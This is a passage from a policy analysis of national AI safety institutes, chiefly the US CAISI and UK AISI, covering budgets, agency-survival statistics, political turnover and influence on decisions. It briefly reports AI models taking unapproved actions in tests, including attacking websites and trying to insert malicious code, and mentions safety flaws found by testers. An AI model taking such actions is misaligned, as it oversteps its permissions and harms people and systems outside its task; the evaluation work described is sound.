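Obernolte thought $20 million was too little for his own bill. According to Roll Call, he offered an amendment at the House Science Committee's June meeting to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. He expected to know more before the bill reached the full House. FedScoop gives the same account and adds that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

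Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a different explanation, citing two people familiar with the committee's discussions. They said a procedural rule had stopped the larger amendments before anyone could formally introduce them. The rule prevents a bill from authorizing more money for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and CAISI's ceiling was $20 million.

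The two accounts contradict each other on whether a member formally offered the amendment. Roll Call and FedScoop are probably right, because they describe what happened in a public meeting. But Transformer's sources may be right about why the figure stayed at $20 million. Members of Congress often offer an amendment they know can't pass, speak about it and withdraw it. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also said he favoured more money but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill", a sensible worry if a higher figure would have broken a rule.

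In both accounts, the members who spoke about CAISI's funding wanted to increase it, so the failed amendment is weak evidence that Congress doesn't care about the institute. It does show that support on the Science Committee achieves little without the appropriators, who control the money and, if Transformer is right, also limit how much other committees can promise.

### What adequate funding would cost

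IFP estimated that a limited CAISI, able to run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, would cost $26 million a year. A CAISI equipped to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan would cost an estimated $84 million a year.

To get the larger figure, IFP split the work into four parts and estimated the staff for each:

- *Expertise:* $3.5 million to bring frontier AI researchers into government.
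- *Tests and standards:* $24.6 million to develop them.
- *Monitoring:* $13.7 million to run the tests and follow AI progress, including abroad.
- *Outreach:* $10.2 million to share findings, work on international standards and coordinate with industry.

These add up to $52 million, or roughly 150 people at $350,000 each. Managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million. IFP sets computing at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overheads, or less than $6 million. That seems low for an office meant to test every important model repeatedly, since testing AI agents on long tasks uses a lot of computing power.

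The Federation of American Scientists proposed a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, which it estimated would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The centre would do more than IFP's. It would warn the president directly about emergencies and have a computing facility secure enough to protect model weights from foreign governments.

| Annual funding | Share of IFP's limited version ($26m) | Share of IFP's equipped version ($84m) | Share of the Federation's range ($67m–$155m) |
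|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, $10m | 38% | 12% | 6–15% |
| With half the loan, $15m | 58% | 18% | 10–22% |
| H.R. 9363, $20m | 77% | 24% | 13–30% |
| Trump's 2027 request, $27m | 104% | 32% | 17–40% |
| Great American AI Act draft, $100m | 385% | 119% | 65–149% |
| UK AISI, £66m (about $83m) | 317% | 98% | 53–123% |

The last row converts pounds at $1.25, the rate the Federation used. The row is only a rough guide, because the estimates describe American tasks and salaries.

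Both organizations want a bigger CAISI, so neither is a neutral source. IFP says in one place that CAISI needs "at least" $84 million and in another that it needs "up to" that amount. It also checked its staffing estimate against UK AISI's, so the close match with the British budget is not independent confirmation. The best support for the lower estimate comes from the administration, which asked for $27 million and had no obvious reason to support a think tank's figure. On that evidence, CAISI has less than half the money it would need to do a basic version of its job. The case for $84 million depends on whether the government really wants everything in the Action Plan, which recommends tasks to agencies but does not legally bind them.

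### Comparing CAISI with UK AISI

In July 2026, Transformer wrote that UK AISI had "almost six times the funding of CAISI, with more than three times its staff". The funding claim holds up if CAISI's loan counts as funding. UK AISI's £66 million is 5.5 times CAISI's $15 million at $1.25 to the pound, and 5.9 times at $1.35.

Without the loan, the gap is wider. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, from November 2026, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which is correct at the lower exchange rate. In 2025, the Federation's memo put it at roughly one-tenth. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from the loan and the exchange rate, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

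IFP says CAISI would get $850 million a year if the US spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does. This looks too high. The British government spends about £1.3 trillion a year in total and the US federal government about $7 trillion, so the same share would give CAISI around $355 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending.

The claim about staff is harder to check because Transformer gives no headcounts. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams of unstated size. At IFP's cost per person, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on contracts or computing. UK AISI could plausibly have more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but this isn't certain because CAISI could also have people on loan from other agencies who don't appear in its budget.

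### Losing people and replacing them

In February 2025, American news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees as part of the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires and are the easiest to dismiss. A young office is very vulnerable to such cuts, however important its work, because nearly everyone in it is new. AP reports that CAISI has "experienced departures" but gives no number, so it is unclear how many staff were dismissed and how many left for better jobs.

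There has been more turnover among CAISI's leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director within days, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. He still held both jobs in November. By October the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. If they stayed on the Commerce Department's payroll, the center's headcount would not change, even though an office of perhaps 40 people would have lost much of its leadership.

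Federal pay makes it harder to replace people who leave. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and thinks the government would have to use special hiring powers to pay senior researchers more. Kratsios told the House hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", a few years in government before returning to industry. If CAISI works that way, a steady stream of departures is normal, and how quickly it fills the posts and whether the new people are as good matter more.

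Money alone won't fix recruitment. H.R. 9363 would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, and Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. Britain pays more in total but has its own obstacles. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, rigid promotion rules can frustrate staff, and slow security clearance can keep experts who haven't lived long in Britain out of classified discussions.

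UK AISI faces another risk because its parent department no longer exists, and it now has to compete for money inside a new and larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, told ministers such a reorganization would take 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and asked for assurance that the institute would keep its momentum. The new department's first full budget will be a better test of the British commitment than the £66 million from the old department.

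### Can a small office be enough?

A budget measures what a government puts into an office, and a few very good people can matter more than a large staff. Transformer says many observers credit CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work. The Federation thinks CAISI is badly underfunded but says CAISI has consistently produced rigorous evaluations. Elsewhere in the US government, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews nearly every significant federal regulation with only about 50 people.

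That office is influential because presidents have ordered agencies to send it their draft rules. CAISI has no such power over AI companies. Its work also takes more labour than reviewing documents. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem or got around it, and trying different software tools to bring out its full abilities. Three talented people can design a good test, but they can't run it on every new American and Chinese model. IFP acknowledges that a finished set of tests may last for years, so CAISI could need its biggest staff at first and fewer people later.

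The published record so far suggests, though not decisively, that larger institutes find more vulnerabilities. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. But in June the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and CAISI may have told the companies about problems privately. Its lack of visible findings could therefore be due to limits on what it may publish rather than a lack of money.

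Records of what CAISI wanted to test and couldn't would help separate the two explanations. If it regularly skipped models or shortened tests because it had too few people or too little computing power, then its budget is limiting it. If it finished the tests and officials ignored them, more money would do little. An increase to $27 million would also let observers run a rough experiment by comparing how many serious flaws CAISI and UK AISI found in the same models before and after the increase. The comparison would only work if the White House let CAISI report its results.

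## Which commitments survived a change of government?

The American and British safety institutes both kept operating after the governments that founded them left office. How strongly this indicates durable attention depends on how often government offices close, which political scientists have been tracking for fifty years.

### How often agencies die

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) examined the popular opinion that government agencies "hardly ever die" by comparing the American federal organizations that existed in 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 of the earlier group, about 15 percent, had disappeared.

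Kaufman's method favoured agencies that survived. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 existed on neither of the dates he compared, so it never entered his data. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) note in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that Kaufman admitted his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following agencies from their creation. He included agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in its official manual, except advisory bodies and research institutions. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59 percent) had ended by the end of 1997. The article misprints the share as 62 percent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, cleaned up the same data,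 removed agencies that were always meant to be temporary, and found that 227 of 398 (57 percent) had ended.

The New Deal's offices had a lower survival rate, though over a longer period. Boin and colleagues followed 63 organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, and 16 still existed in 2007.

These totals depend on what counts as a death. Lewis counted an agency as dead only if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed together. A new name alone did not count, nor did the transfer of a whole agency to another department. Boin and colleagues counted mergers and splits as deaths, but not a change to an agency's name and some of its functions. CAISI counts as having survived under both definitions.

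### What raises the risk

Both studies of postwar agencies estimated how political conditions affect an agency's risk of closing in a given year. The figures in the Carpenter and Lewis column below were calculated from coefficients in one of their models, using the hazard formula applied earlier to executive orders.

| Condition | Lewis | Carpenter and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the agency's creation | 67% higher risk | 62% higher |
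| One party holds the presidency and Congress | about double | 65% higher |
| Statute created the agency | about half the risk of one created by executive action | about a third of the risk of one created by executive order |
| Department created the agency by its own order | – | 32% lower than for an executive order |
| Agency has its own line in the budget | no clear effect | no clear effect |

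The last row gives some reason to doubt that money is a sign of durability. But it records only whether an agency had a separate budget line, not whether the money was growing or was enough for the job.

Needing to save money doesn't seem to make closure more likely either. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large. Closing an office costs money at first, and the government often has to pay someone else to do the same work.

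Age matters too. Anthony Downs, of the issue-attention cycle, had argued in 1967 that a bureau is in most danger when it is new and gets safer every year. Carpenter and Lewis thought the risk should start low, because politicians know little about a new agency and closing it is hard to undo. They wait for failures to pile up. Once they have closed the worst agencies, those that remain are mostly sound and the risk falls again. One of the models they used to test this was:

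risk at age t = (p/t) × (λt)^p / (1 + (λt)^p)

Here λ sets how quickly agencies close, and p sets how the risk of closing changes with age. The risk falls from the start if p is 1 or less, as Downs expected, and rises before falling if p is above 1. Their estimate of p was about 1.35. If half of all agencies have closed after 12 years, the risk peaks at about five and a half years.

The exact year is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives five years, its conclusion gives twelve, and its year-by-year estimates can't distinguish year two from year five. Even the evidence that the first year is safer than the fifth is fairly weak.

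Government organizations can also end without a change of party. In the New Deal data, 83 percent of the organizations that ended did so while Democrats held both the presidency and Congress, so Roosevelt's own party was usually responsible. Organizations with a basis in law lasted 37 years on average, and the others lasted 23. The eight created by executive or departmental order averaged less than nine years, but that is a small group and some of them were emergency relief bodies.

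In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), Lewis found that agencies last longer if Congress shields them from the president, for example by giving their leaders fixed terms or requiring a balance of parties among them. He argues that Congress has less reason to close such agencies because they stay closer to what it wants. CAISI has none of these protections.

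### What three years of survival is worth

Carpenter and Lewis's data contain 227 closures in about 6,300 agency-years (one agency existing for one year), a yearly risk of 3.6 percent. At that rate, about 90 percent of new agencies (0.964³) would have survived the three years from late 2023 to late 2026 without any special commitment.

The American institute had worse odds than that. Until January 2025, the president who founded it was in office and government was divided. Since then, the president has been from the opposing party, which also controls both chambers of Congress. In the simpler of Lewis's two models, those changes multiply the yearly risk by exp(0.52 + 0.67), or 3.3. His model raises the risk further when control of the whole government passes from one party to the other, but that did not happen here because Republicans already held the House in 2023.

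Even an agency with three times the average risk of closure would have about an 80 percent chance of surviving two years, so survival under Trump is weak evidence that the commitment is durable, though closure would have been much stronger evidence that it wasn't.

These figures are only a rough guide to the safety institutes. Lewis's data leave out offices too small to be listed in the government's manual, and an office of perhaps 40 people inside another agency may well be one of them. Small offices are probably easier to close.

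If the risk peaks around the fifth year, the most dangerous period is still to come. The American and British institutes turn five in November 2028, the month of the next US presidential election. But Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and agencies are safer under divided government.

### The American institute under Trump

A new government can change an office's name, remit, people, money and outputs. An office that keeps its people, money and outputs has survived, even if its name changes. Its remit shows whether it still serves its original purpose.

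Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". A second renaming, in 2026, added "Super Intelligence" to the name.

The office's remit changed less than its name. Under Biden it had focused on understanding and defining AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Lutnick wanted more attention to the potential of commercial AI, but kept its evaluations of safety and vulnerabilities. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his instruction to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity,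 and chemical weapons", all of which the old institute had also worked on.

Lutnick also gave the centre new work, including looking for "malign foreign influence" from the AI systems of America's adversaries. It would also be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, according to a presentation by NIST (2025). Most of what he dropped was the broader language about responsible and fair AI, which NIST had already begun removing from its instructions to research partners that spring.

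The word "demonstrable" could have excluded a lot. In 2025, an official who disliked the idea of AI escaping human control could have called it speculative and told staff to work on something else. Calling it speculative would be harder to justify after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, but the institute's standards had always been voluntary. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". His description was more accurate than Lutnick's for the first year, although he was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive and so had a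 reason to describe the change that way.

The institute's outputs support him. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. By July 2026 it was working with those two companies and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and its scientists were examining unreleased models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Its published research did shift, though. In late 2024 it published tests of American models with its British counterpart, while NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions that its later reports included assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

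*Money* was roughly flat, as the budget figures showed. The commitment to *people* was the weakest. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House removed Collin Burns, who was director for only days in April 2026, after realizing that he had once worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. A fixed term set by Congress, one of the protections Lewis studied, would have made that removal harder.

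By November 2026 the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), and the centre still had no permanent leader or new publications.

The damage came late. A scorer in January 2026, twelve months after the change of government, would have given the institute full marks for survival and might have marked its direction as *kept*. By December the correct mark was *altered*. The scorecard's twelve-month period is long enough to show whether a new government closes an office right away, but too short to show how it will use an office it keeps.

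### The British institute under three prime ministers

Labour defeated the Conservatives in the UK general election of July 2024. In August the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that nobody had set aside the money. It kept the safety institute, which already had staff, a budget and models to test. Ministers revived the supercomputer in 2025 with up to £750 million.

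The institute's name changed to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Labour had been in office for seven months by then, so the change of party is a poor explanation. The American election is a more likely one, because the announcement came days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris.

The institute's remit narrowed slightly. Its 2023 founding document said its mission was to minimize "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and covered harms to society as well as dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which was mostly true. It still worked on more than ordinary crime, and a few months later it launched a fund for research on alignment, meaning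 how to make AI systems do what people intend.

The *people* mostly stayed. Ian Hogarth, an investor whom Sunak's government had chosen to lead the original taskforce, remained as chair under Starmer. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which fits the institute's new name. *Money* and *outputs* also continued, as the comparison with CAISI showed. The institute's direction counts as *kept*, though a coder who cared a lot about bias would reasonably choose *altered*.

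Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in 2026. Both are Labour, so this is not a change of government under the scorecard. It still tested the institute, because Burnham's government moved it to a new department. Lewis would not count such a transfer as the death of an agency. But British ministers have tended to close agencies that earlier ministers created, especially ones that get a lot of press, and good performance has not protected those agencies. No law names the institute, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament.

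### The promised British bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto also promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two weeks after the election, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but it listed no AI bill.

In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within the next year. The bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. In February 2025, researchers still expected to see the bill's text within weeks.

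Ministers were reportedly holding back the bill promised in the manifesto to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June, Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which meant at least another year's delay. By early December 2026, more than two years after the manifesto, the government had still not introduced the promised bill.

The February forecast looked reasonable. Labour had made the promise in its manifesto, a minister had given a date, and the party had a majority of more than 170 seats. By convention, the House of Lords does not block manifesto bills, so the government could almost certainly have passed one.

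They would have done better to ask what the government would lose by waiting, which was almost nothing. No company had to prepare for duties that nobody had written down, few voters were asking for them, and an angry White House was a more immediate worry. On the scorecard, a manifesto promise gets 0 for legal basis, the same as a speech. A forecaster who predicted each month from July 2024 onwards that the promise would not be fulfilled that month would have been right every time.

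Nor did a hostile successor kill the bill. The party that promised it has been in power throughout.

### Canada and South Korea

Canada's proposed AI law did not survive a change of prime minister, even though the same party stayed in power. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The Act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, and ministers later proposed adding general-purpose models. It was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, ahead of his resignation, and all unfinished government bills lapsed.

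The Canadian AI Safety Institute had opened only in November 2024. It kept its original name (its initials are also CAISI) and continued to fund research, partly through the research organization CIFAR. It had a five-year budget, so keeping it required no new decision. Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in March 2025 and won an election in April, could have brought the Act back, but his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would not revive it in its old form.

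Carney and Trudeau are both Liberals, so the institute has not yet faced a government led by another party. The Act's fate is easier to interpret, because it was a weak commitment even while its sponsors were in office. They had not passed it in two and a half years.

South Korea's law has fared better. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by a huge majority on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, won the presidency in June 2025, and the Act still took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026.

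The Korean law requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and manage risks throughout a model's life. It also provides for a national safety institute, which had opened under Yoon, so the institute has the kind of legal basis that CAISI's supporters want for it.

This was a milder test than it looks, because Lee's party controlled the Assembly that passed the Act and had voted for it. His government has also been lenient on enforcement. It promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines, which rules them out before January 2027, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000). By December 2026 the law's duties were in force, but no company had yet paid a fine for ignoring them.

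### The summits and the network of institutes

No single government can end an international process, but each new government can decide whether to turn up and what to sign.

| Summit | Main text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, on safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU |
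| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the US or the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration, on the benefits and spread of AI | More than 80 countries, including the US and China |

The number of signatures has roughly tripled since Bletchley, but the texts have moved away from frontier risk, so signature counts are a poor measure of commitment to safety. Getting 80 governments to agree that AI should benefit everyone is easier than getting them to agree on what to do about a dangerous model.

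Refusing to sign a vague statement is poor evidence that a country has lost interest in frontier AI. When Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, its government was funding the largest of the national safety institutes, and it complained that the text covered national security too thinly.

The summit series survived several changes of government among its participants, but mainly in name. The scientific report on the risks of advanced AI that governments commissioned at Bletchley, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, has stayed closer to its original form. Full editions of this report, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

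The network of safety institutes also lasted. Governments agreed in Seoul to create it, and its ten members, counting the EU, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the US election. The United States was the first chair. The members kept running joint tests of AI models in 2025. That December they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

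The new name leaves out "safety" but describes the technical work fairly well. It also let the United States, where most frontier developers are based, remain a member. That was probably worth a clumsy title, because the body has no treaty and little money of its own.

### What kind of commitment lasted

The table adds two cases from earlier sections, the EU's AI Act and the American duty to report on large models.

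| Commitment | Change it faced | What changed | Alive in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American institute | Biden to Trump | Name, remit, leaders and, in 2026, published outputs | Yes |
| British institute | Sunak to Starmer, then Burnham | Name, edges of remit, parent department | Yes |
| Canadian institute | Trudeau to Carney (same party) | Little | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yoon to Lee | Fines on hold | Yes |
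| EU AI Act and AI Office | New Commission, same president | Some duties delayed | Yes |
| Network of institutes | Biden to Trump, among others | Name, coordinator | Yes |
| American duty to report on large models | Biden to Trump | Everything | No |
| British computing projects | Sunak to Starmer | Shelved, then partly revived | No |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | None (lapsed first) | – | No |
| Promised British bill | Starmer to Burnham (same party) | Scope and date | Only as a promise |

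Offices with staff and money survived most often, and the two laws that legislatures had passed also survived. The commitments that did not survive were an order, some money that had only been announced, and a bill that never passed. This matches the research on executive orders, where the measures that lasted were those that had already put people or equipment to work.

Ten cases can't establish much, and an opposing party took power in only some of them. If each of the four offices, in Washington, London, Ottawa and Brussels, had an 80 percent chance of surviving, all four would survive 41 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, all four would survive 66 percent of the time. The survival of all four is therefore close to what ordinary bureaucratic inertia would produce.

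The list may also repeat Kaufman's mistake, because it includes only commitments prominent enough to follow. If a ministry set up a small AI team in 2023 and disbanded it in 2024, the team would be missing. Lewis makes the same point about older agencies, which seem more durable than they were because people have mostly forgotten the ones that no longer exist, such as the Grain Futures Administration.

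## Does an office that survives still influence decisions?

A government office can have a legal basis, a steady budget and a long life without affecting a single decision. These show how much support the government gives the office, but its influence depends on whether ministers, officials and companies act on its findings.

Being ignored can help an office survive. A developer has a reason to lobby against a testing institute that delays a profitable AI model, but no such reason to lobby against one whose reports nobody acts on. Closing the ignored institute would also take effort that a busy minister can put into other work.

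The AI consortium at NIST, the federal agency that houses CAISI, seems to have survived this way. NIST set it up in 2024 so that companies, universities and other groups could contribute to standards for measuring AI safety, and it grew from about 200 member organizations to about 280. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In May 2026 it dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and invited more members. The consortium would get 2 for survival and 0 for influence on the scorecard, though it may have done useful work in private.

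### Access, findings and changed decisions

An office needs access to a model to find problems with it. A legal right of access is better than an invitation, because a developer that can refuse will be most tempted to do so when it expects bad news. The office also needs access early enough to test the model before release. If a developer publishes a model's weights and the office tests the model a week later, anyone may already have a copy.

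When an office publishes its findings, outsiders can compare them with what the government or company then did. Some findings, such as an unrepaired flaw that criminals could use, should stay confidential for a while. But if an office never publishes anything, outsiders can't check whether it influences decisions.

The best evidence is a decision that changed because of a finding. It isn't enough that the finding and the decision point the same way, because officials may have made up their minds before the tests. One way to express an office's influence is as a difference between two probabilities:

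influence = P(restriction given an alarming finding) − P(restriction given a reassuring finding)

If officials would restrict a model 70 percent of the time after an alarming finding and 20 percent of the time after a reassuring one, the office's influence is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.5. If they would restrict it 70 percent of the time whatever the office found, the office's influence is zero, even though most of its alarming findings would appear to have led to restrictions. Nobody can observe both probabilities for the same model, but a record of what officials planned before they saw the results would help show whether the findings changed their decisions.

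Influence is easiest to trace when it leads to a software repair. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out computer tasks for users, and that it had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI would hardly have made those repairs without knowing about the flaws. A coder in January 2026 could therefore have given CAISI a 2 for influence. The scorecard counts only the past twelve months, so by December 2026 CAISI needed a newer example.

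### CAISI's standing in 2026

In April, the White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* and Transformer both report that he had held the job for four days.

In May, a notice about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. A June Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says White House officials told CAISI to take the notice down. CAISI was still working with all three companies in July, so removing the notice had not ended the agreements.

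The same article supports Transformer's account of the halt to CAISI's published assessments. It says the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing them while the government implemented Trump's June order on voluntary testing. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing role and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

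The year's clearest test of CAISI's influence also came in June. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, made Anthropic stop offering its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign users on national security grounds, according to Straight Arrow News. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days before Anthropic took it offline, and that CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what it could do.

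Yet Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. According to Transformer, CAISI also played only a peripheral part in the government's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

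This account of CAISI's small role deserves some caution. It comes from one outlet, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on AI safety, and the article argues for a stronger CAISI. But it fits a Wall Street Journal report that a national security memo the White House published in June named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

The changes in CAISI's position since the summer have been mixed. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped. The White House finished its framework for voluntary testing that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So outsiders could not check how much of the testing the framework assigned to CAISI.

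The plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House followed in October. CNA reports that they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios to help run the centre. A White House official said the move would bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

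Both could be right. Officials who work down the hall from the president's advisers are more likely to be heard than officials in a small office at NIST. But outsiders will find their advice harder to trace, and any influence it has may reflect the standing of three people more than that of the office they came from.

CAISI has also become publicly active again. On 28 October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the chemistry risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. On 24 November, the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for instance when trying to make a weapon. The term "SI" comes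 from a September executive order that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is also the reason for the centre's latest name.

The benchmark and the guidance may improve testing elsewhere, but neither replaces the model-by-model assessments that the White House stopped. A minister or a customer can't learn from a guide to measuring uplift whether a new model is dangerous.

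The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power, and had called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. This support looks like the dependence that Patashnik found behind lasting reforms, so it is a good sign for CAISI's survival. It is weaker evidence of influence, because although OpenAI may value CAISI's technical skill, it may also prefer a tester that can't delay a release over security officials who might.

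On this evidence, a strict coder would give CAISI 0 for influence in December 2026. A more lenient one could give it 1 for the technical meetings that Fall held with Anthropic and government officials during the Mythos dispute. Some of CAISI's advice may have changed decisions in secret, and the score should go up if the White House releases records showing that it did.

### What UK AISI gets by consent

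UK AISI has no right to test models. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, often before release, and some describe the results in system cards, the safety documents published with new models. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities.

These credits are better evidence than an institute's own claims, because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its product. But a company decides what goes into its system card, and it may list a flaw without fixing it. Anthropic gave a clearer example of influence in September 2025, when it said that work with the British and American testers had exposed a weakness that led it to restructure part of its safeguards. Like OpenAI's repairs, that change is now too old to count toward the scorecard.

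The institute has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to its hosts. In August 2026, it announced that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions during tests, including attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code, according to *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report from Reporter.gr.

The British institute has advantages within government that CAISI lacks. Transformer notes that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham read out parts of a letter from the institute to a committee of senior MPs. In *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Lynch and Corbett quote the letter's conclusion that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although the institute said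 it was "highly uncertain" about this.

Prime ministers rarely read out the findings of a government office this small, so the institute clearly deserves a 1 for influence on the strength of the letter. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that day, which he will chair. That would justify a 2 if the institute's advice had prompted it, but the letter had reached him only that weekend, and he had probably planned the committee before then. Earlier advice from the institute may have played a part, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

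### Six weeks without some American models

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting UK AISI test it first, which showed the weakness of relying on consent. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that no organization outside the United States had access to the model.

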